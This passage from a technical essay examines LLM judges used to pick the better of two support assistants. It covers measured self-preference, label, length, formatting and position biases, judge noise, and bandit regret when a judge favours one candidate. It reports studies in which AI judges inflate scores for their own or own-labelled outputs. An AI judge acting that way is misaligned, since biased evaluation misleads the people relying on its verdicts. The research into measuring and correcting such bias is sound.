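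All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more for selections labelled as another model's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, labelling proposals as the judge's own raised their overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12.

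Labelling texts with real model names can also bias judges through the models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), which used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges, the preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% under their true label to about 18% under Gemini's name. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that labelling texts "human" or "AI" shifted the literary judgments of both people and 13 models. This effect would matter to a company comparing an assistant with its own staff.

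Newer judges seem to react less to names, at least on average. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four documents he had written, and changed only the filename. When the filename credited the judge's own model family instead of a rival, the average score on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.04 lower for GPT, 0.10 lower for Claude and 0.05 higher for Gemini. Scores for individual documents changed much more. Claude's own label lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56 and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. In a small check, Claude scored the exam answer 0.69 higher with its own label than with no label when the text was sent through one service, but only 0.01 higher through another. Four documents are too few to say which kinds of text are most at risk.

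In the medical rankings, revealing the models' names weakened self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places, so a label doesn't always help the judge's own model. A label can affect a selection only if the judge sees it, but some systems pass model names along with the answers or ask a judge to review "your previous answer". Because the candidates then have different labels, the resulting bias differs between them.

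### Length and formatting

Verbosity bias, a judge's preference for the longer of two answers of comparable quality, can affect any selection in which one candidate writes more than another. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) traces this finding to work from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-4 showed the bias and so raised the win rates of wordy models.

Longer answers are often better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

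Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges for verbosity bias, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The researchers conclude that verbosity bias has become much smaller, but warn that they used a single pairwise prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

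*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias, uses a more direct test, pairing each answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long that adds no facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Bias towards padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
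|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The same judges can look unbiased on ordinary pairs and heavily biased on padded ones. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, and a judge that favours padding in some cases and brevity in others may show no overall correlation with length. The padded pairs isolate length, so they are the better test for a company worried about filler, but there are only 50 of them and one model wrote all the padding. All five judges also usually detected when a shorter answer had lost necessary content, so they didn't reward length alone.

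Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik's score for bias towards Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose with the same content was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Whether these biases change a selection depends on the pool of candidates. Two prompts that produce answers of similar length and layout gain about equally from them. If one prompt asks for a thorough answer with bullet points and the other for three plain sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro will probably favour the first even where the second serves customers better. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatting would favour the first prompt, and its preference for brevity the second.

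### Position

Position bias mainly concerns pairwise verdicts. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders, then counting how often the verdict changes or calculating how far the first answer's overall win rate is from 50%. Norman and colleagues found a distance of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again, so repeating a question in the same order would not reveal its bias.

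The win rate can also be near 50% when many verdicts depend on the order of the answers, because verdicts that favour the first place and verdicts that favour the second cancel out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, swapping the order changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict in 30% to 32% of cases on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 27% to 28%.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a distance of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' tests on conversations. On pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more balanced, choosing the second in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times.

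If the algorithm randomises the order, each candidate gets the favoured place half the time, so position bias alone gives neither an advantage. If it always shows the current assistant first, the bias depends on the candidate. With a distance of 0.192 and two equally good assistants, the one in the favoured place would then win about 69% of the comparisons.

Randomising the order of answers may not be enough to correct position bias when the effect of position depends on what an answer looks like. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that judges always declared a tie between identical plain answers, but that order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations. Scoring answers separately doesn't fully avoid position bias either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of items in a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21%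 to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the lowest measured bias.

### From a reported bias to a score offset

None of these studies measures how much a judge would overrate a particular support assistant. Estimating that offset requires converting the reported bias to a scale from 0 to 1 and assuming that it also applies to support answers. In the running example, suppose again that B runs on the judge's model, A doesn't, and the judge otherwise scores correctly. A's true lead is 0.04, so a net offset above 0.04 in B's favor makes the judge score B higher.

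Dividing the label effect of 0.43 points by the six-point span of the 1-to-7 scale gives an offset of about 0.07, close to the 0.08 in the example. This assumes that the prompt labels B's answers as the judge's own and A's as another model's, that the seven ratings are evenly spaced, and that the judge reacts to support answers as it does to story elements. Part of the 0.07 may be a penalty on A instead of a bonus for B, but only the difference affects their order.

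The excess that Roytburg and colleagues measure applies only to wrong answers, so its effect on B's score depends on how many of B's answers are wrong. If the true score is the share of answers that are right, 34% of B's are wrong. Suppose the judge passes those answers 20 percentage points more often than it should, which is the excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500. B then gains 0.34 × 0.20, again about 0.07. This assumes that an excess in pairwise votes produces the same excess when the judge passes or fails answers one at a time. An excess of about 12 points would cancel A's lead, but most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested were below that.

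| Reported bias | Conversion | Offset | B's judge score (A has 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author labels, story elements (Chae and colleagues) | 0.43 / 6 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Author labels, research proposals (Chae and colleagues) | 0.20 / 9 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Own wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B (Roytburg and colleagues) | 0.34 × 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Self-bias after controlling for human scores (Spiliopoulou and colleagues) | none | 0.02 | 0.68 |

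B wins in two of the four cases. If A's true lead were 0.01 instead of 0.04, B would win in all of them.

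## What does random noise in the judge cost?

If the judge were noisy but not biased towards assistant B, A's average judge score would approach its true score of 0.70, and B's would approach 0.66. After 50 answers each, B might still be ahead by luck, but the chance of that falls towards zero as scores accumulate. Noise therefore delays the choice of A but doesn't prevent it, and the delay is longer when the noise is larger compared with the 0.04 gap between the true scores.

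### Scores needed for a gap of 0.04

For two candidates whose scores follow normal distributions with the same variance σ², Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, give the size of a fixed test that picks the wrong one with probability at most δ. It needs about

8 × σ² / gap² × ln(1/δ)

scores in total, half for each candidate. Some of the variance has nothing to do with the judge, because an assistant answers some requests better than others. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04, and a noiseless judge needs about 600 scores to separate A from B with 95% confidence. A judge whose noise also has a standard deviation of 0.2 doubles the variance and therefore needs about 1,200. The gap matters more, since its effect is squared. With the same noisy judge, a gap of 0.02 takes about 4,800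 scores and a gap of 0.2 takes about 48.

Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores with unknown averages, a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough has no advantage over one with a fixed number of scores. The averages are unknown here. If the company knew both averages and only had to find out which assistant had which, stopping early would require a quarter as many scores on average. With more than two candidates, each losing candidate adds a term of order 1/gap² to the number of scores needed, according to a lower bound that *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) cites, so near-ties use up most of the budget.

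Comparing the assistants on the same requests reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels. If the quality of A's and B's answers has a correlation of 0.5 across requests, pairing cuts the 600 scores to 300. With the noisy judge it cuts 1,200 only to 900, since the noise in two separate judge calls doesn't cancel. (A bandit that sends each request to one assistant can't pair at all.)

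Noise also raises regret, but not by much in this example. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret by Lai and Robbins, which for normally distributed scores is 2σ²/gap × ln T when the number of rounds, T, is large. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 18 with the noiseless judge and 37 with the noisy one, while using B throughout would give a regret of 400.

### Flipped verdicts

In pairwise feedback, noise means that the judge picks the wrong answer. Suppose each support answer is either right or wrong, and the judge picks the right one when only one is right and picks at random otherwise. A's chance of winning a comparison is then ½ plus half its true lead, or 0.52. If m is the margin over one half, here 0.02, the number of comparisons needed is about ln(1/δ) / (2m²), or 3,700.

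Now let the judge reverse each verdict with probability e. A wins either when it should have won and the judge doesn't reverse the verdict, or when it should have lost and the judge does:

(½ + m)(1 − e) + (½ − m)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)m.

The margin is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2, the margin falls to 0.012 and the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 2.8, to 10,400. The factor is 1.6 at e = 0.1 and 25 at e = 0.4. At e = 0.5, the verdicts contain no information.

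Much of the original 3,700 is needed only because the judge tosses a coin when A and B are both right or both wrong. If A and B make mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on 43.6% of requests. If the judge declared a tie on the rest, the company could discard those comparisons and would need only about 1,600 in total, including the ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often real verdicts flip by repeating each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. If e were 0.136 for every pair, the number of comparisons needed would nearly double. But the rate varied widely across questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the questions had rates above 20%. Flips matter less when they occur mostly on close pairs, because those pairs contribute little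 to the margin. The pairs were also close by design and both models are now old, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for a current judge on ordinary requests.

All of this assumes that e is the same for both candidates. With single pass-or-fail scores, random reversals change a candidate's average from μ to e + (1 − 2e)μ. If the judge reverses 20% of its scores for A and 10% for B, A's average becomes 0.62 and B's becomes 0.628, so B wins. Reversals that depend on the candidate in this way are bias, even though each one is random, because collecting more scores only brings the averages closer to 0.62 and 0.628.

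An algorithm can undo such flips if it knows their rates. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) assumes the algorithm knows them, because the system flips users' feedback on purpose to hide what any one user said. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) uses the same idea, and its regret bound depends on the square of the slope relating true averages to flipped ones. For symmetric flips, that square is again (1 − 2e)². The support company has no record of its judge's flip rates.

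### Asking the judge again

An obvious remedy for noise is to have the judge score each answer several times and use the average. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts, for the case where a model answers each question repeatedly. The same algebra applies when a judge scores each of n answers K times:

variance of the average = (item part + judge part / K) / n.

The item part is the variance between answers in the judge's long-run average score, and the judge part is the variance when the judge scores the same answer again. If each is 0.04, as in the example above, scoring n answers once each gives a mean score with variance 0.08/n. Scoring each answer four times lowers the variance to 0.05/n, and no number of repeats lowers it below 0.04/n. Using the same 4n calls to score 4n different answers lowers it to 0.02/n.

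So repeats make sense only when new answers are scarce or expensive. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

K = √( (judge part / item part) × (cost of an answer / cost of a judge call) ).

If the variance between answers equals the variance from the judge's noise, and an answer costs nine times as much as a judge call, it is best to score each answer three times. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar balance between the number of items and the number of repeated scores for a fixed benchmark. In both cases, the company has to estimate the two variances first.

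Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes it choose its most probable output, but this cheaper approach may not remove the judge part of the variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* still found some flips at that setting. Miller warns that lowering the temperature can also move variance into the item part. In his example, a true-or-false test whose average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the item part triples from 1/12 to 1/4. At temperature zero, a judge that would have passed an answer 60% of the time always passes it, so repeating the judgment no longer reveals any doubt.

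Even at an ordinary temperature, a judge often repeats its mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models decide ten times whether each answer in a test set matched a reference. They measured the correlation ρ between repeated verdicts separately for right and wrong answers, so that real differences in correctness couldn't inflate it. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93. N verdicts with correlation ρ are worth

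N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. For Qwen3-32B, with ρ = 0.717 under the standard prompt, ten verdicts were worth 1.34 independent ones, and the formula puts the limit at 1.39. In a simulation with ten verdicts per item, a majority vote classified 99.6% of items correctly at ρ = 0 but 92.7% at ρ = 0.25, a correlation lower than any on that dataset. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 11 repeats usually recover the majority of 50, but if the judge errs consistently on an item, that majority is wrong too.

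A larger sample of requests averages out these persistent errors if they help A on some requests and B on others, but not if they consistently favor the same candidate. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the two kinds of error using 350,000 scores from nine judges that rated dozens of systems three times on each item. One term in the error variance measures how differently the judges treat particular systems, and adding items or repeats doesn't reduce it. With a single judge and unlimited items, the smallest difference that Anand could reliably detect was between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. That is 0.08 to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, at least twice A's lead. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which increases the disagreement. When judges compared answers in pairs, this term almost vanished.

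Anand also reports that caching can hide a judge's noise. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of an earlier response, so the judges appeared to have no noise.

### More queries for the noisiest answers

When it is worth scoring answers repeatedly, some need more repeats than others. A judge may give a simple factual answer the same score every time, but give widely varying scores to advice about leadership. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) treats each answer as a candidate in a bandit problem and divides a fixed number of judge queries among the answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score.

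If the variances are known, their algorithm ROBIN always queries the answer with the highest σ²/n, where n is the number of scores it already has. Each answer ends up with a share of the queries proportional to its variance. ROBIN-HOOD handles unknown variances by first querying every answer equally often, then applying the same rule to a cautious upper estimate of each variance. Saha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error of either algorithm is at most of the order of

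√( sum of all variances / number of queries ),

up to logarithms. Equal allocation replaces the sum with the number of answers times the largest variance. For one answer with variance 1 and nine with variance 0.01, that means 10 instead of 1.09, and an error about three times as large.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, 30 times on each of four qualities. The simulated judge then returned one of the stored scores at random. With GPT-4.1 nano scoring helpfulness, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for equal allocation. After 100,000 queries, equal allocation's largest error was still 0.291. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method roughly halves the number of queries needed. ROBIN-HOOD at 50,000 queries had a lower error than equal allocation at 100,000 in four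 of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and an error 0.02 to 0.06 higher in the other four.

The result also depends on tuning. The opening phase used about 20,000 queries, and when Saha and colleagues shortened it to about 11,000, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries. A company choosing between two assistants would gain less in any case, because it needs each assistant's average over many answers, where random errors on single answers largely cancel.

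*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and unknown variances. If judges differ only in price and noise, the best choice is the one with the lowest price times variance, so a judge with five times the variance of another is worth using at a tenth of the price. But judges also differ in their average scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges scoring the same output was two to four times that of one judge scoring it repeatedly. Some of the spread between judges comes from differences in general leniency, which cancel if one judge scores every candidate.

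### Duels between prompts

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use pairwise verdicts to find a good prompt without human labels. Their algorithm, PDO, counts wins for every pair of prompts and draws plausible win rates from those counts. It first picks a prompt that beats as many others as possible in the draw, then the strongest opponent that the first prompt hasn't clearly beaten yet. A judge compares the two prompts' answers to the same questions. PDO also occasionally adds a variation of the leading prompt to the pool. It had the highest accuracy among the label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

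To measure the effect of judge errors, Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and compared Llama 3.3 70B with an oracle that always prefers the more accurate prompt. The oracle led PDO to the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, PDO's leading prompt reached about second place on two tasks, Tracking-7 and Web of Lies, but stayed between sixth and eighth on Geometric, which asks for the name of a shape from its drawing commands. The judges' accuracy on questions where the two prompts gave different answers followed the same pattern:

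| Task | Accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking-7 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Web of Lies | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Geometric | 0.59 | 0.87 |

PDO overtook a rival method on Geometric when Claude was the judge, after previously losing to it. If a judge's errors were random flips, an accuracy of 0.59 would multiply the number of comparisons needed by 31, while an accuracy of 0.87 would multiply it by only 1.8. The more accurate judge would therefore be cheaper overall even if each call cost ten times as much.

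Wu and colleagues call these errors noise, but their experiment doesn't show that the errors are random. Random flips at a rate of 0.41 could keep PDO from finding the best prompt in the available rounds, but so could a judge that consistently picks the wrong answers of certain prompts, in which case extra rounds wouldn't help. The oracle comparison also overstates how much of the delay the judge causes, because the oracle ignores the questions on which the worse prompt does better.

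### Routing between models

A router chooses a model for each request instead of one model for all of them. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) have two models answer each request and learn from a verdict on which answer is better. They give each model a utility r for the request, which combines quality with cost, and use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of noise:

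probability that model 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The flip rate here depends on how close the two models are in utility. If their utilities are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. The better model has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. This is more realistic than a constant flip rate e, and it fits the uneven flip rates in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

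The algorithm that Chiang and colleagues use has a regret bound of order d√T, where d is the number of features that describe a request and a model. The bound holds only if utility is a linear function of those features. When they built the features from a general-purpose text-embedding model, regret kept rising at an almost constant rate, and the router learned only after they fine-tuned the features.

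The noise model also guarantees that the better model wins more than half of its comparisons. If a judge in effect adds a constant to one model's utility, the judge's verdicts still fit the noise model's formula, so the router learns the inflated utility instead of the true one.

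## What happens to the guarantee when the judge favours one candidate?

When a judge overrates one candidate by a constant amount, the bandit proofs still hold for judge scores, because each candidate's judge scores vary around a fixed average. The algorithm therefore loses little judge score compared with always using the candidate with the highest average. Its loss in true score, however, depends on how much the judge's bias differs between candidates.

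### From judge regret to true regret

Write m(k) for candidate k's average judge score, which is its true score μ(k) plus its bias b(k). Judge regret, R_J(T), is the total judge score lost by not having used the judge's favourite from the start. When the algorithm picks candidate a, the true loss in that round splits into two parts:

μ(best) − μ(a) = [m(best) − m(a)] + [b(a) − b(best)].

The first bracket is never larger than the round's judge regret, because the judge's favourite scores at least as high as the truly best candidate. The second bracket is a's excess bias, the amount by which the judge favours a over the best candidate. Adding up the rounds, and replacing each excess with the largest one in the pool, gives

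R(T) ≤ R_J(T) + T × max over k of [b(k) − b(best)].

Bandit theorems bound the judge regret, for example to the order of √T, but not the other term, which grows in proportion to T if the judge favours another candidate over the best one.

In the running example, assistant B has an excess of 0.08, so the inequality allows a loss of 0.08 per round on top of the judge regret. An algorithm that settles on B actually loses half that, 0.04 per round, or about 400 over 10,000 rounds. The inequality overstates the loss here because it treats the first bracket as at least zero, when it is 0.70 − 0.74 = −0.04.

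With only these two candidates, the lower an algorithm's judge regret, the higher its true regret. Each round on A adds 0.04 to the judge regret and each round on B adds 0.04 to the true regret, so the two always sum to 0.04 × T over T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, picking at random has an expected true regret of 200, while always following the judge has a true regret of 400. An upper-confidence-bound rule with the textbook margin is slow to separate candidates this close, but over a million rounds it very likely tries A at most about 69,000 times, so its true regret is at least 37,000 out of a possible 40,000.

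### When a bias does no harm

The best candidate keeps the highest average judge score exactly when, for every other candidate k,

b(k) − b(best) < μ(best) − μ(k).

In words, each candidate's excess must be smaller than its true gap. A bias towards B that is smaller than A's true lead of 0.04 therefore leaves A in front, but it slows the selection because the algorithm has to detect a smaller gap. The table gives the number of scores needed for 95% confidence with the judge from the discussion of noise.

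| B's bias (A has none) | A's lead in judge scores | Eventual choice | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.08 | A | 300 |
| 0 | 0.04 | A | 1,200 |
| +0.02 | 0.02 | A | 4,800 |
| +0.03 | 0.01 | A | 19,000 |
| +0.05 | −0.01 | B | 19,000 |
| +0.08 | −0.04 | B | 1,200 |

With a bias of 0.08, the procedure names B as the best after the same number of scores, and with the same stated confidence, as it would name A under an unbiased judge. A bias of 0.03 is harmless to the final choice, but each round on B then costs 0.04 in true score for every 0.01 of judge regret. As long as the order survives, a candidate's true regret is its judge regret multiplied by

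true gap / (true gap − excess),

which grows without limit as the excess approaches the gap.

To reverse the order of two candidates, a bias must exceed the true gap between them. Choosing the worse candidate loses that gap each round, so the loss per round can't exceed the bias. Near-ties are therefore easy to reverse, but choosing the wrong candidate loses little. The loss is larger when the judge greatly overrates a weak candidate. Suppose the company adds a third assistant with a true score of 0.60 and a bias of 0.15. Its average judge score is 0.75, so it beats both A and B, and the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.10 per round. A larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that a biased judge badly overrates, whereas with an unbiased judge, a weak candidate only adds the trials needed to rule it out. Prompt optimizers that keep adding variations of the current leader are especially exposed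 to this risk of overrating.

### Regret balancing on the example

ED2RB, the regret-balancing algorithm that estimates each learner's regret coefficient directly, also moves towards B. The following heuristic calculation treats A and B as learners of fixed quality, ignores the confidence margins and sets the minimum coefficient to 1.

Write n_A and n_B for the numbers of plays. B has the higher average judge score, so its estimated coefficient stays at 1 and its balancing potential is √n_B. A trails by 0.04, which makes its estimated coefficient 0.04 × √n_A once that number exceeds 1. This happens after 625 plays, and until then A and B take turns. From then on, A's potential is 0.04 × √n_A × √n_A, or 0.04 × n_A. The algorithm keeps the potentials level, so

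0.04 × n_A = √n_B, with n_A + n_B = T.

| Rounds | Plays of A | A's share | Judge regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,207 | 22% | 88 | 312 |
| 100,000 | 7,599 | 7.6% | 304 | 3,696 |
| 1,000,000 | 24,689 | 2.5% | 988 | 39,012 |

The judge regret stays just below √T, consistent with the theorem for ED2RB, but the true regret per round rises from 0.031 to 0.039 and approaches 0.04.

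The margins slow this down. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, as in the earlier doubling example, A and B take turns until each has had about 22,000 plays. A run of 10,000 rounds would be split evenly and lose 200. After a million rounds, A's share would have fallen to about 4%.

Real base learners may do worse than this, because their quality can change during the run. A learner that trains on the judge's scores moves towards whatever the judge overrates, so its excess can grow. The inequality still holds if its maximum is taken over every policy that a learner might play.

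### Two worlds with the same scores

Analysing the judge's scores more carefully can't solve the problem. Ao and colleagues prove this for procedures that use the requests and the judge's scores but never audit an answer. They assume nothing about the bias except that all scores lie between 0 and 1. For any such procedure, there are two worlds that produce the same distribution of judge scores but have different best candidates. In at least one of them, the procedure picks the wrong candidate with probability ½ or more.

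Suppose that the judge and the reviewer both pass or fail each answer.

| | Judge passes | Reviewer passes in world 1 | Reviewer passes in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Assistant B | 74% | 66% | 74% |

In world 1, the judge wrongly passes 8 of every 100 answers from B. In world 2, it agrees with the reviewer on every answer. The judge's scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so a procedure picks A with the same probability p in both. It errs with probability 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Collecting more scores doesn't change this, and the theorem covers procedures that can stop at any time.

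The same reasoning gives a minimum regret. Each round on B adds 0.04 to the regret in world 1, and each round on A adds 0.04 in world 2. However the algorithm divides its rounds, its expected regret is at least 0.02 × T in one of the two worlds. The best candidate is even harder to identify when there are more candidates. With ten, there can be ten worlds with identical judge scores and a different best candidate in each. Any procedure picks at least one of the ten with a probability of 10% or less, so in the world where that candidate is the best, the procedure is wrong at least 90% of the time.

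The argument works only if the bias can be large enough to reverse the order. If the company knew that the judge could favour B by no more than 0.03, world 1 would be impossible and a judge lead of 0.04 would show that B is better. In general, the judge is right to rank its favourite first whenever the favourite's lead over each rival is larger than any possible bias towards it. But the judge's scores can't provide that limit on the bias. The published measurements of self-preference and label effects convert to offsets of up to about 0.07, so a lead of 0.04 is not conclusive. Human audits can provide more direct evidence, since a reviewer passes 66% of B's answers in world 1 and 74% in world 2.

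### A limit on total corruption

Another approach limits the total error over the whole run. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by problems such as click fraud and fake reviews, where most of the data is honest. In its model, each candidate draws an honest reward in every round, and an adversary may then change the rewards. The adversary knows the past rounds and the algorithm's current probability of picking each candidate, but not which one it will pick. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any candidate's reward, and C is the sum of these corruptions over all rounds.

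Even a small C can make an ordinary algorithm fail. Elimination algorithms, for example, permanently drop a candidate once its average is clearly below another's. An adversary can get the best candidate dropped by corrupting only the first rounds, on the order of log T of them.

If the company knows C, it can add C/n to the usual margin, because corruption can't shift the average of n scores by more than that. If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of the elimination algorithm in parallel, with some copies getting many of the rounds and others very few. A copy that runs with probability 1/C is exposed to only about one unit of corruption on average, so it behaves almost as if the data were uncorrupted. When a copy that gets few rounds eliminates a candidate, all the copies that get more rounds drop it too.

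For K candidates, the resulting regret bound contains a term of order K × C / gap. For A and B, with a gap of 0.04 and C = 10, this term is 500 before logarithms and constants. That is more than the 400 the company could lose by using B in all 10,000 rounds.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove the division by the gap. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length. It estimates each candidate's gap using only the previous epoch, then plays that candidate a number of times roughly proportional to 1/gap². It never eliminates a candidate, so one that looked bad because of corruption is played again in each epoch. Corruption now adds a term of order K × C to the regret, or 20 in the same example. But the constants are too large for a run this short. With two candidates, 10,000 rounds and a permitted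 failure probability of 0.05, BARBAR's first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C. Gupta and colleagues show this with one candidate that always scores 1 and another that always scores 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, an adversary swaps the two scores with probability ½, which produces C units of corruption on average. The scores from those rounds contain no information about which candidate is better, so in at least one of the two cases (the first candidate is better, or the second is), any algorithm picks the worse one at least half the time and loses about C. Knowing C in advance doesn't help. Lykouris and colleagues give a similar example with a loss of C/2.

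These lower bounds apply to regret measured in honest rewards, which correspond to true scores. They don't contradict EXP3's guarantee, which keeps regret of order √T even if an adversary sets every reward, because that guarantee also counts the corrupted rewards. On the swapped scores, as Gupta and colleagues point out, EXP3 makes up for its losses in the honest rounds with gains in the corrupted ones. A company that pays for true quality doesn't benefit from those gains.

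A judge that adds 0.08 to B's score in every round produces a C of 0.08 × T, or 800 over 10,000 rounds. BARBAR's corruption term is then of order 1,600, four times the company's maximum possible loss. The wider margin for a known C gives no useful guarantee either. Its 800/n term, where n is a candidate's number of plays, never falls below 0.08 because n cannot exceed 10,000, so the algorithm alternates between A and B throughout the run. Gupta and colleagues discuss a closely related case, in which the adversary corrupts each round independently with a fixed probability η. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from a shift of up to η in the candidates' averages, and the regret bound gains a term of η × T.

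The model is much more useful for temporary faults. Suppose a software error shows the judge author labels for 500 rounds, adding 0.08 to B's score in each, before the company fixes it. C stays at 500 × 0.08 = 40 however long the service runs, so the loss per round from this fault goes to zero.

### Regret balancing over corruption levels

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses a meta-learner to deal with an unknown amount of corruption, C. Each base learner assumes a different value of C. Assuming more corruption makes a learner more robust but raises its regret when the data is uncorrupted, while a learner that assumes too little fails. The meta-learner runs the base learners side by side, samples one in each round, and compares them with a form of regret balancing.

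In reinforcement learning, an adversary can corrupt both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Wei and colleagues prove regret of order √T + C without knowing C, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Some earlier bounds were of order √T + C². After a million rounds with C = 2,000, the newer bound is about 3,000, while the earlier ones are about 4 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

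Corruption can do more damage when an algorithm predicts rewards from features, as many routers do. Wei and colleagues show that a straightforward extension of a standard algorithm for linear contextual bandits can have regret of order √(C × T) if at most C rounds are corrupt. With the same numbers, √(C × T) is about 45,000. They recover the √T + C bound for this setting, but only with an algorithm too slow to be practical.

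A constant bias makes the √T + C bound linear in T as well. It also gives the meta-learner no basis for selecting a more cautious base learner, because the judge's scores in world 1 have the same distribution as an unbiased judge's scores in world 2, where the learner that assumes no corruption is the right choice.

### Large errors in a few scores

Bandit algorithms can tolerate corruption throughout a run if it affects only a minority of the scores and the uncorrupted scores differ enough between candidates. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) assume that each reward is uncorrupted with probability 1 − ε, where ε is less than ½, and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution, so the error can be any size. Their example is a beekeeper who compares treatments against mites by counting the dead mites, and sometimes miscounts.

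Here the total corruption grows in proportion to T, but regret can still grow only logarithmically. The algorithm, HuberUCB, replaces the ordinary average with Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of scores far from the rest. The support company could use it if a parsing error occasionally recorded a score of 0.80 as 80.

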